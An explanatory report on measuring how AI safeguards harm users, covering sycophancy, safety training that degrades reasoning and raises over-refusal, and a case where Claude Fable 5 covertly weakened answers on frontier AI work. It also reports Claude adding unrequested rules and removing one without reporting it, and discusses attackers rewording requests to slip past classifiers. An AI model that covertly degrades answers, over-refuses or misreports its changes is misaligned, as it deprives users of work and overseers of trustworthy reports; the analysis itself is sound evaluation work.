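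Greater confidence can also hide sycophancy. Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and the probability of the user's. If a model gives its own answer a 70% chance and the user's 20%, its lead is ln(70/20), or 1.25. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 changes the answer. Suppose further training raises the model's lead to 4.6, with probabilities of 98% and 1%. A suggestion can now reduce the lead by 3, twice as much as before, without changing the answer. Counting changed answers would show an improvement even though the user's opinion had gained influence. Developers can see these probabilities and should report the change in the lead as well as the number of changed answers.

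Part of that shift may not be sycophancy. In Yao and colleagues' tests, merely mentioning an option, with a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor. Factual tests should therefore include a version that mentions the wrong answer without endorsing it, and only the additional shift when the user claims to believe that answer should count as sycophancy.

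Developers should score factual questions, feedback, advice and objections separately, because an average could hide a large increase in sycophancy in one of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found that three proposed kinds of sycophancy produced very similar text but distinct patterns of activity inside a model, so a fix for one may not fix the others. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing measures and found that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Advice often has no correct answer, so a developer could ask people outside the company to read both replies for a sample of pairs and judge whether the differences are reasonable.

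The developer should run the test on each proposed change, on all the changes combined, and again after release, and should decide in advance how large an increase in the score is acceptable. Some of the prompts should be kept out of training so that the test remains an independent check. A higher score shows that the model has become more sycophantic, but to find out whether users are worse off, the developer needs to compare them with a holdback, a random group of users who keep the old version.

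## Finding outputs that the safeguard has distorted

A safeguard distorts an output when the model answers the request but the safeguard makes the answer less true, complete or capable. Sycophancy is one kind of distortion. A developer can also weaken answers on purpose without telling users, but in the cases below nobody intended the damage.

Counting refusals can't detect distortion, because the model still answers the question, and it can make distortion look like progress. Suppose a model refuses 10% of medical questions, and the developer retrains it to answer half of those with vague advice that omits the dose. The refusal rate falls to 5%, but the patients still don't know how much to take. Complaints are also unreliable, because people who ask for a fact usually can't tell that the answer is wrong.

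### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that generated images of people. Within three weeks there was an outcry over its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the feature on February 22 and published an explanation the next day (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

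Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the error in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog might not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as historical scenes. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

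Counting refusals could have revealed the excessive caution but not the historically inaccurate images. A picture of a Black Viking is not a refusal, and a test that checked only whether images showed a range of people would have scored it as a success.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better launch processes and tests, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google began restoring images of people about six months later, in August 2024, with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better test sets, more testing by people trying to provoke failures, and clear product principles. Google still did not allow images of minors or photorealistic, identifiable people. The announcement gives no results for historical accuracy, so it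 doesn't show how far Google had corrected the fault.

Researchers couldn't measure the fault in Gemini because Google had switched the feature off. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two other image models on 756 groups of people from history, with and without an added instruction to show diverse people. They scored each image on whether it included and left out the right racial groups. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without the instruction and about 56.5% with it, so the instruction added about eight points to an error rate that was already 35%. Someone who looked only at the images made with the instruction could have blamed it for all the errors.

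Wan and colleagues then kept the instruction but added Wikipedia facts about each event to the prompt. Accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than with no instruction. An automatic classifier labeled the race of the generated faces, so its errors affect all these figures.

Standard bias tests would probably not have caught Gemini's error. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias. It also introduced a test of 16,000 questions. In half of them, the right answer depends on the group, as when a synagogue hiring an executive director may legally prefer Reform Jews to Presbyterians. In the rest, the model should treat the groups alike, so a model that always or never distinguishes between groups fails half the test. Wang and colleagues also found that telling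 a model to avoid bias can turn a correct factual answer into a wrong one.

### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier research found preference training reduced models' ability in translation and reading comprehension.

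In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in three open 32-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. They trained each model further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal. Another, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before the response. The table gives the results for one model, s1.1-32B, on a US maths competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 maths problems (MATH500).

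| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score below the 40.8% of the model it was built from, so the model lost more than it had gained from learning to reason. The loss from SafeChain is less certain, because AIME has only 30 questions and the model got three fewer right. In one example, the model trained on SafeChain was supposed to refuse a request for a Spanish swear word, but it answered and gave the wrong word.

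SafeChain training did worst on another of the three models, LIMO-32B. It lowered the model's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing its rate of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These results show what can happen when safety training is crude. Huang and colleagues describe their method as a simplified version of what developers do, and their method included no maths or science examples to maintain those skills.

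Later work suggests that much of the damage comes from using safety examples written by a different model, as developers often do. Training on them also pushes the model towards an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. Its average reasoning score was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Its average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten examples (96.3%) than with the originals (99.5%). In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples from the start.

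Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper from November, try to remove the conflict during training itself. At each step they calculate the adjustment to the model that would most improve safety, *g*ₛ, and the one that would most improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative, they subtract the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

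new *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, the reasoning adjustment is (1, 0) and the safety adjustment is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the formula changes the safety adjustment to (0, 0.8), which has 80% of the original length and no longer opposes the reasoning adjustment. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the formula assumes small steps, and only on the kinds of task that the developer includes when calculating *g*ᵣ.

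The method largely avoided the loss. Average scores on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 points for one with 7 billion, and rose by 0.5 points for one with 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, dropped from 86.6% to 85.3% on a broad knowledge test.

But the treatment seems to have done harm elsewhere, by making the model refuse more harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, the untreated model refused 4.7% on average. The treated model refused 47.7%, or 22.3% after extra training on harmless requests. The good reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores reported alongside them match that version's. A developer who measured only reasoning would have missed this tenfold rise in over-refusal.

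All these studies used open models, because outsiders usually can't get the version of a commercial model from just before its safety training. Only the developers can say how large the loss is in Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT.

### Fukui's simulated groups

A safeguard that works in English may have a different effect in another language. Fukui tested this with groups of ten AI agents, each playing a resident of a closed facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment of anyone who resisted, and enforced silence. None, some or all of the agents in a group received an alignment instruction, about 200 tokens long, to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

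Fukui scored each conversation on an index of "collective pathology". The index rises with the share of messages that contain private thoughts or sexual words, and falls with the share that contain protective words. The table compares groups in which every agent had the instruction with groups in which none did. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. A negative number means the instruction improved behaviour. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

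| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (+0.06 to +1.92) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to +0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to +0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to +0.68) |

The improvement in English is fairly consistent across models. The harm in Japanese appeared only in Llama, and even there the interval nearly reaches zero. Fukui had not predicted this harm and did not preregister that first study.

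Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations with Llama in 16 languages. The index was higher with the instruction in eight languages, most in Dutch, Italian and French, and lower in the other eight. Chance alone could produce a roughly even split if the instruction had little effect in many of the languages. When Fukui analysed the eight "worse" languages together, including groups in which only some agents had the instruction, the increase was not statistically significant, though the decrease in the other eight was.

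Whether behaviour in those languages got worse is also debatable. The two sets of languages differed in private thoughts, which agents in the "worse" set wrote more of under the instruction, but not significantly in sexual or protective language. In Japanese, 74% of agents refused the order to be silent when all had the instruction, compared with 52% when none did, which looks like an improvement. Fukui discounts these refusals because they appealed to group harmony instead of confronting the person responsible. But about 89% of protective messages in Japanese took that form with or without the instruction.

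Fukui tried to correct this with a further instruction to address people by name. The Japanese agents did so more often, but the index rose instead of falling. The increase was within the range of chance.

Each condition had only 10 to 15 runs, and the index depends on keyword lists. Claude translated the scenarios, and no native speakers checked the translations. The alignment instruction was in English throughout, so Llama may have handled an English instruction badly in a Japanese conversation. Fukui acknowledges this possibility, and a Japanese version would have tested it. The experiments give developers a good reason to test safeguards in every language they serve, but don't establish that alignment harms Japanese speakers.

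### Comparing outputs with the safeguard on and off

To find distortion, a developer can run the same tasks with the safeguard on and off and have people grade the results without knowing which is which. For a filter or an instruction, "off" means removing it in a private test and changing nothing else. For a fallback, the developer compares the less capable model's answers with the main model's. For safety training, the cleanest comparison is between two copies of the model whose training differed only in whether it included the safety examples.

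The tasks should be harmless and have answers that graders can check. Some should come from the safeguard's own subject, including cases where its general rule gives the wrong result, such as historical scenes for a rule about diversity. Others should be unrelated to it, because Huang and colleagues found the damage in maths and science. The model should attempt each task several times, since its answers vary.

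Before seeing any answers, experts list what a good answer to each task must contain. Graders then receive the answers in random order and score each for accuracy (the share of its factual claims that are true) and completeness (the share of listed items it includes). Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can avoid false statements by saying very little. Stock warnings may reveal which version of the model wrote an answer, so graders should also guess the version. If they guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not blind.

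Evaluators should count refusals separately and compare the two versions only on the tasks that both answered. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the version without the safeguard answers all of them and gets 80 right. The version with the safeguard refuses the 20 hardest and gets 70 of the other 80 right. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the version without the safeguard got 75 of those same 80 questions right, so the safeguard reduced the number of correct answers on them by five.

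The developer should then split the results by language. These figures are also invented.

| Language | Tasks | Correct with safeguard off | Correct with safeguard on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 720 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 0 points |
| Spanish | 150 | 129 (86%) | 126 (84%) | −2 points |
| Swahili | 50 | 40 (80%) | 28 (56%) | −24 points |
| All | 1,000 | 889 (88.9%) | 874 (87.4%) | −1.5 points |

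The overall fall of 1.5 points hides serious damage in Swahili. The safeguard caused only the change within each language, not the ten-point gap between Swahili and English that existed without it. With 50 tasks, the estimate is also rough. If 15 Swahili answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 9 to 39 points. The developer should therefore test roughly the same number of tasks in every language, even those with little traffic, and have native speakers check the translations. If the safeguard is an English instruction, the developer should also test a translated version.

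The developer can split the test by user group in the same way, wording each question as a patient, a doctor, a student or a security analyst would, since *IatroBench* found that models told patients less than they told doctors. Testing more languages or groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the developer should repeat the test on new tasks wherever a change appears.

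## Judging hidden safeguards and the loss of trust

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard designed to weaken answers to certain requests about AI development without telling users. Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day, and by June 11 it had replaced the safeguard with a visible one. Weakened answers could do only limited damage in two days, but the episode also made people doubt answers that the safeguard had never affected.

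### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. The safeguard targeted work on the most capable ("frontier") language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as changing the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" (a fixed push to the model's internal activity) or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

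The main reason for restricting such work, according to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), is that Fable 5 might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without equally good safeguards, though Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe this risk is. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also said it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models.

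Anthropic did not hide Fable 5's other new safeguards. One detects distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. It is easy to confuse with the hidden safeguard because both hinder competitors. But users of Anthropic's apps who set off the distillation safeguard got a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

| Type of request | At launch | After the change |
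|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Same |
| Suspected distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Same |
| Frontier model development | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer, with no notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

Quiroz-Gutierrez blurs the distinction by writing that the hidden safeguard switched users to a less capable model. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude now get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

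Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that when a leading company uses its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, it advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power. The reversal did not address that objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible version but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

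### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one. Attackers who see a notice know that their wording has failed, so they can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. Suppose a rival laboratory tries 20 wordings, each with a 10% chance of getting past the classifier. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and the laboratory sees immediately which one it was. To cut that chance to 18%, the developer would have to widen the classifier until each wording had only a 1% chance of getting past it, and the classifier would then catch more harmless requests.

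If the safeguard is hidden, the laboratory gets 20 answers that all look cooperative and has to work out which are good. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks, but only 60% when weakened. The laboratory would have to try about 80 tasks with each of two wordings to have a good chance of telling which one works.

A hidden safeguard can give the same protection as a visible one while covering fewer requests. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. When it announced the visible version, it warned users to expect more false positives while it improved the classifier. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the hidden safeguard was the friendliest option for users, judged only by the answers they got, but he still considers it a serious mistake.

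Mowshowitz also points out, correctly, that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, since training shapes what a model avoids. But limits set in training apply to every user, so outsiders can find them by testing the model. A safeguard that acts only on flagged requests can leave the model's test scores intact while some customers get a weaker product than the one tested.

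### What users lose

A graduate student might ask Fable 5 for code to train a small model on several machines. If the classifier mislabels this as frontier work, Fable 5 could, without notifying the student, write code that runs at half the proper speed. The student may then spend a week looking for their own mistake, or conclude that the method doesn't work. With a notice, they could rephrase the request, try another model or appeal.

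Hiding the safeguard also deprives the developer of the complaints it needs to correct the classifier. After the change, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. Users couldn't have reported the hidden version's mistakes because they couldn't see it. The 0.03% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier was wrong, because it covers all the requests Anthropic expected to weaken, rightly or wrongly. An outside auditor could have read a random sample of flagged requests and published an error rate without helping attackers.

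The secrecy may also have worked best against people it wasn't aimed at. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries. A well-funded laboratory that had read the system card could afford to run the comparison of 160 tasks, which the student would probably never think of doing.

It is also hard to weaken a model in one subject without disturbing the rest of its behaviour. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, the version of the same model that it gives to vetted partners. Anthropic mentions these failures because the model showed apparent distress. It says the safeguard it launched caused no increase in that distress, but doesn't say whether it still caused some reasoning failures.

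### Why doubt spreads beyond the affected requests

The 0.03% figure is an average over all of Anthropic's customers, so it understates the effect on the organisations affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. They may well have sent more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but even at ten times the average it would be 3%, a hundred times the overall figure.

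Other users also have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, because models make ordinary mistakes that can look like sabotage. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of requests by accident, and the safeguard weakens another 0.03%. For a typical user, the chance that a given poor answer was deliberate is only 0.6%. For someone who builds training systems and has 10% of their requests weakened, it is 67%. Neither user can tell which case applies to them, because neither knows what the classifier flags.

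Mowshowitz argues that users worrying about 3% of requests would do far more damage than a visible safeguard that affected 0.3%. The table shows this as hours lost per million requests. Both percentages are his hypotheticals, and the times are invented.

| | Hidden safeguard | Visible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | 300 | 3,000 |
| Time lost on each | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time lost on affected requests | 300 hours | 500 hours |
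| Other answers that users double-check | 30,000 | 0 |
| Time lost double-checking, at 5 minutes each | 2,500 hours | 0 hours |
| Total | 2,800 hours | 500 hours |

Once double-checking is included, the hidden safeguard does more than five times as much harm as the visible one. A developer who counted only the affected requests would still choose the hidden safeguard. It would do less harm overall only if users double-checked fewer than 2,400 answers, or 0.24% of the total. The table favors the visible safeguard because its figures are based on the assumption that users who see notices believe nothing else is going on. Users may not believe this, especially if the same company has hidden a safeguard before.

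### Damage to safety work

Because nobody can count the biological attacks that a filter has prevented, the public has to take the developer's estimate partly on trust. If people decide that one safeguard was a pretext for hindering competitors, they may start to doubt the others.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this criticism within a day of the release. In a post that Goldman quotes, he called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Ball did not reject safeguards in general, and according to Mowshowitz, he thought Anthropic quickly did the right thing once it understood the reaction.

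Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies open models, made a related criticism in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, although he found them oversensitive. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned AI", and thought the inconsistency cast doubt on the company's other safety policies. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research as well. When it did so two days later, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair trust.

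Critics like Lambert, who in a sense competes with closed models, had reasons to be angry about any restriction on AI research, but their objection also applies to safety research. A researcher who uses Claude to write and run experiments needs to know that a negative result comes from the experiment and not from a safeguard. The restriction's stated examples concerned frontier development, but researchers who couldn't see the classifier couldn't confirm that it hadn't affected their own work.

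Secretly weakening a model also makes it harder to spot when the model misbehaves on its own. Anthropic's card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could do serious harm. While the hidden safeguard was running, a developer whose Claude-written code kept failing could not have told whether the cause was sabotage by a misaligned model, the safeguard, or an honest mistake, so reports of real sabotage would have been easy to dismiss.

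Visible safeguards can affect safety research too, because people learn to write around them. Mowshowitz quotes one user who avoided the word "improve" when asking for help with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and another who removed every mention of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He presumes they were mostly joking, but if researchers did this seriously, their notes would be harder for colleagues to understand.

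### Suspicion after the reversal

In late November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano said this happened "at every stage" of machine learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research while the model was in use. But it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. This made the model about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas.

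Limiting a skill in training avoids one fault of the June safeguard, because harmless and suspicious requests go to the same model. The developer still has to tell users about the limit, or they may mistake it for sabotage. Users also can't get around it by rewording a request or proving that their work is legitimate.

Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, also complained that Claude had added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. According to Pearl's description of the log he posted, Claude appears to agree to a rule about race, then later removes it without reporting the removal. Arbus said that some of the complaints looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that users could ask it to review and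 remove such rules.

If Arbus is right, nobody intended the damage. That matters more when deciding how much to blame Anthropic than it does to a customer whose software no longer does what they asked. An unreported change has the same practical effect as a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic should measure how often unreported changes happen instead of relying on its good intentions.

These complaints don't prove that the June episode caused the later suspicion. Kozloski had a specific grievance that might have made him angry anyway, and Goldman notes that developers had already complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code. But Arbus had to explain that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card were circulating. More than five months after Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard, people were still using it as evidence against a different model.

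### Measuring the loss of trust

Online anger is a poor measure of lost trust because the people who post are not a random sample of users. Ordinary surveys can have the same problem. Suppose 5% of users are angry and 40% of them answer a survey, while only 5% of the others do. Angry users will make up about 30% of the replies, six times their true share. The developer can reduce this error by inviting a random sample, following up with people who don't reply at first, and avoiding words such as "sabotage" in the questions.

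Goldman, Quiroz-Gutierrez and Pearl report much anger but give no figures for how many users left. The clearest example of switching is Schirano, who built a tool that sends his Claude work to other models, Astra or Neon, but he is only one user and an unusually motivated one.

A developer can look for switching in its own records, but many customers use several models, and a laboratory may move its most sensitive work elsewhere while its total use of Claude grows. The developer should therefore track the kinds of work that the safeguard affects, and ask a random sample of customers what they now send to other companies. Even then, customers may have moved for another reason. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally because Anthropic required the right to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days. The new classifiers depended on the stored data,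 so the restriction was a result of Fable 5's safeguards, but not of the hidden one.

Cancellations are easy to count but can reflect almost none of the loss of trust. If 3% of organisations cancel in a normal month, and every organisation affected by the hidden safeguard also leaves, the rate rises to 3.1% at most. To detect the effect, the developer would have to compare cancellations among organisations that train models with those among other customers. Some distrustful customers will also stay because they are under contract or no other model is as good. Mowshowitz called Fable 5 the best publicly available model in the same article in which he condemned the hidden safeguard.

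The Fable 5 cancellations are especially hard to interpret because of their timing. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to the model on June 12, a day after revising the system card, because of a US export-control directive. A customer who stopped using Fable 5 that week may have had no choice.

A rise in the use of unguarded models would be the most worrying sign, because users who move to them also lose the developer's other safeguards. Interconnects describes Lambert's colleagues as more determined than ever to build open models after the Fable 5 release. Downloads of open models don't show how many people use them, or why. Nvidia had released Nemotron 3 Ultra, its first flagship open model, the week before Fable 5, so downloads might have risen that June even if Anthropic had hidden nothing. People also use open models for other reasons.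 Hugging Face's responders, for example, ran one partly to keep stolen credentials on their own machines.

A better survey would ask a random sample of users what share of their requests they think the developer secretly weakens, and how often they double-check an answer for that reason. The developer could compare the first answer with the true rate and use the second to estimate how much extra work the suspicion causes. Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim online that the true rate must have been far above 0.03%, but only a random sample could show how many users believed it. The developer should ask the same questions before and after each change to its safeguards, because a single survey can't show whether trust has fallen or was always low.

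## Showing that the safeguard caused the harm

After a developer adds a safeguard, some users complain, cancel or get worse answers, but part of that would have happened anyway. To find out how much the safeguard caused, the developer has to compare these outcomes with what happens without it. The fairest way is to choose at random which users get the safeguard. But detecting rare harms requires very large groups, and some safeguards are too important to withhold from anyone.

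### Choosing the baseline

The hypothetical wide filter described earlier did as much harm as 12,500 wrongful refusals. Suppose that figure covers one month, and the developer could instead have held the model back until a better filter was ready. Users would have kept the older model, which is too weak to give dangerous help but fails on 20,000 harmless requests a month that the new model handles well. Each failure counts as one refusal in the table.

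| Baseline | Monthly harm under the baseline | Monthly harm with the wide filter | Effect of the wide filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50,000 | 12,500 | Prevents 37,500 |
| Narrow filter | 7,000 | 12,500 | Adds 5,500 |
| Delayed release | 20,000 | 12,500 | Prevents 7,500 |

Releasing the model with the wide filter, instead of delaying it for three months, prevents harm equal to 22,500 refusals. Later months don't affect the comparison, because the developer could install the better filter on the same date either way. But the result depends on how much the new model improves on the old one. If the older model failed on only 8,000 extra requests a month, waiting would do less harm than releasing with the wide filter.

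A delay also keeps the new model from more people than the filter does. Biologists whose requests the filter blocks keep using the older model, so they are about as badly off as under a delay. With the filter, everyone else gets the new model three months sooner.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to narrow the filter should compare the current filter with the narrower one, even if the current filter does well against no filter. Delaying release is now a plausible baseline too, since Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a record made at the time of the release decision is better evidence than a company's later claim that it would have waited.

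### Five designs, from strongest to weakest

The strongest design is a random holdback. The developer leaves the safeguard off for a randomly chosen set of accounts, say 5%, and compares them with the rest after a fixed period. As in a drug trial, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the safeguard.

Random assignment should be by account rather than by request. Otherwise the same person would meet the filter on one question and not on the next, and could repeat a blocked question until it went through. The comparison should also include everyone who started in each group. If a filter drives away the users it hurts most, and the developer surveys only those who remain, the filter will look harmless. Holdbacks, the groups left without the filter, are less reliable for measuring protection because a blocked attacker can open new accounts until one lands in the holdback.

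A staged rollout gives everyone the safeguard, but at different times. The developer might switch it on for 1% of accounts in the first week, 10% in the second and all of them in the fourth. The accounts still waiting serve as a control group. If the order is random, the comparison is as fair as a holdback while it lasts, but it misses harms that take months to appear. Many rollouts start with one country or with paying customers instead, and those users may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the safeguard. Some rollouts are also too quick for a useful comparison, such as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which reached all users in about a day.

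Silent running, or shadow deployment, means running a filter on live traffic and recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their test this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This design measures blocks well because it applies the filter to the requests users actually sent. It can't show what would have happened after a block, such as whether the person would have rephrased, found help elsewhere or come to harm. The test period also included the holidays, so it may have contained fewer questions from students and laboratories than usual.

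During a silent run, the developer answers requests that the new filter flags as dangerous, so the developer should keep any existing filter active. Safety training can be tested in a similar way, by giving copies of real requests to the retrained model and comparing its answers with the ones users received.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things change too. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, points out that the traffic reaching a classifier shifts as people find new uses and attackers adapt. Comparison with a group that the safeguard barely affects can help separate its effect from other changes. Suppose 4% of biologists stop using a service in the month before it adds a biology filter, and 7% in the month after. Among historians, the share rises from 4% to 6%. The biologists' share rose by three percentage points and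 the historians' by two, so the filter explains about one point of the biologists' increase, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption can fail, as it did with the older adults in the antidepressant studies.

Complaints are the weakest evidence because they come without a comparison group, but they are the best way to learn of a harm that nobody thought to measure. Sometimes they also establish part of the causal link. If a nurse sees a notice that a filter blocked a request, the filter plainly caused the refusal, and only the consequences of the refusal need proof. A user who gets a flattering or inaccurate answer sees no such notice, so the user's complaint can't show that a safeguard was involved.

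### How many users a test needs

Suppose a developer gives a safeguard to *n* users and sees no case of some serious harm. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs:

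*n* = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 users

Even then, the safeguard could be harming up to 1,000 people on a service with 100 million users. The calculation also assumes that the developer hears of every case. If it hears of only one in ten, it needs 3 million users.

Many harms happen without the safeguard too, so the developer has to detect a rise instead of a first case. Suppose 0.10% of users in the holdback suffer some harm in a given month, and the developer wants to know whether the safeguard raises that to 0.12%. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the safeguard makes no difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 below correspond to those two choices:

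*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0012 × 0.9988 = 0.0021976
- (0.0012 − 0.001)² = 0.00000004
- *n* = 7.84 × 0.0021976 / 0.00000004 ≈ 431,000 users in each group

In a test with about 431,000 users in each group, a rise in the share of users harmed from 0.10% to 0.12% is the difference between about 431 harmed users and 517. Detecting a rise half as large, to 0.11%, would take about 1.6 million users in each group. A developer can't replace 431,000 users with 20 requests from each of 21,550 users, because one person's requests tend to have the same outcome.

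The groups don't have to be the same size. If many millions of users have the safeguard, a holdback of about 200,000 is enough to detect the rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, so fewer people have to go without protection.

The developer can reduce the sample much further by comparing only the users whom the filter would flag. Suppose it flags 1% of users and has no effect on the others. An overall rise of 0.02 percentage points then means a rise of two points among flagged users, from 0.1% to 2.1%. Detecting that takes about 420 flagged users in each group, so each group needs about 42,000 users instead of 431,000. The developer can find the matching users in the holdback by running the filter there without blocking anything. It should count harms in both groups from each user's first flag onwards, because a block may change what a person asks next.

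Large services can meet these numbers for common harms. For rare and severe harms, a test may find no significant difference because it was too small, so the developer should report the largest increase in harm that is consistent with the result.

### When nobody should go without the safeguard

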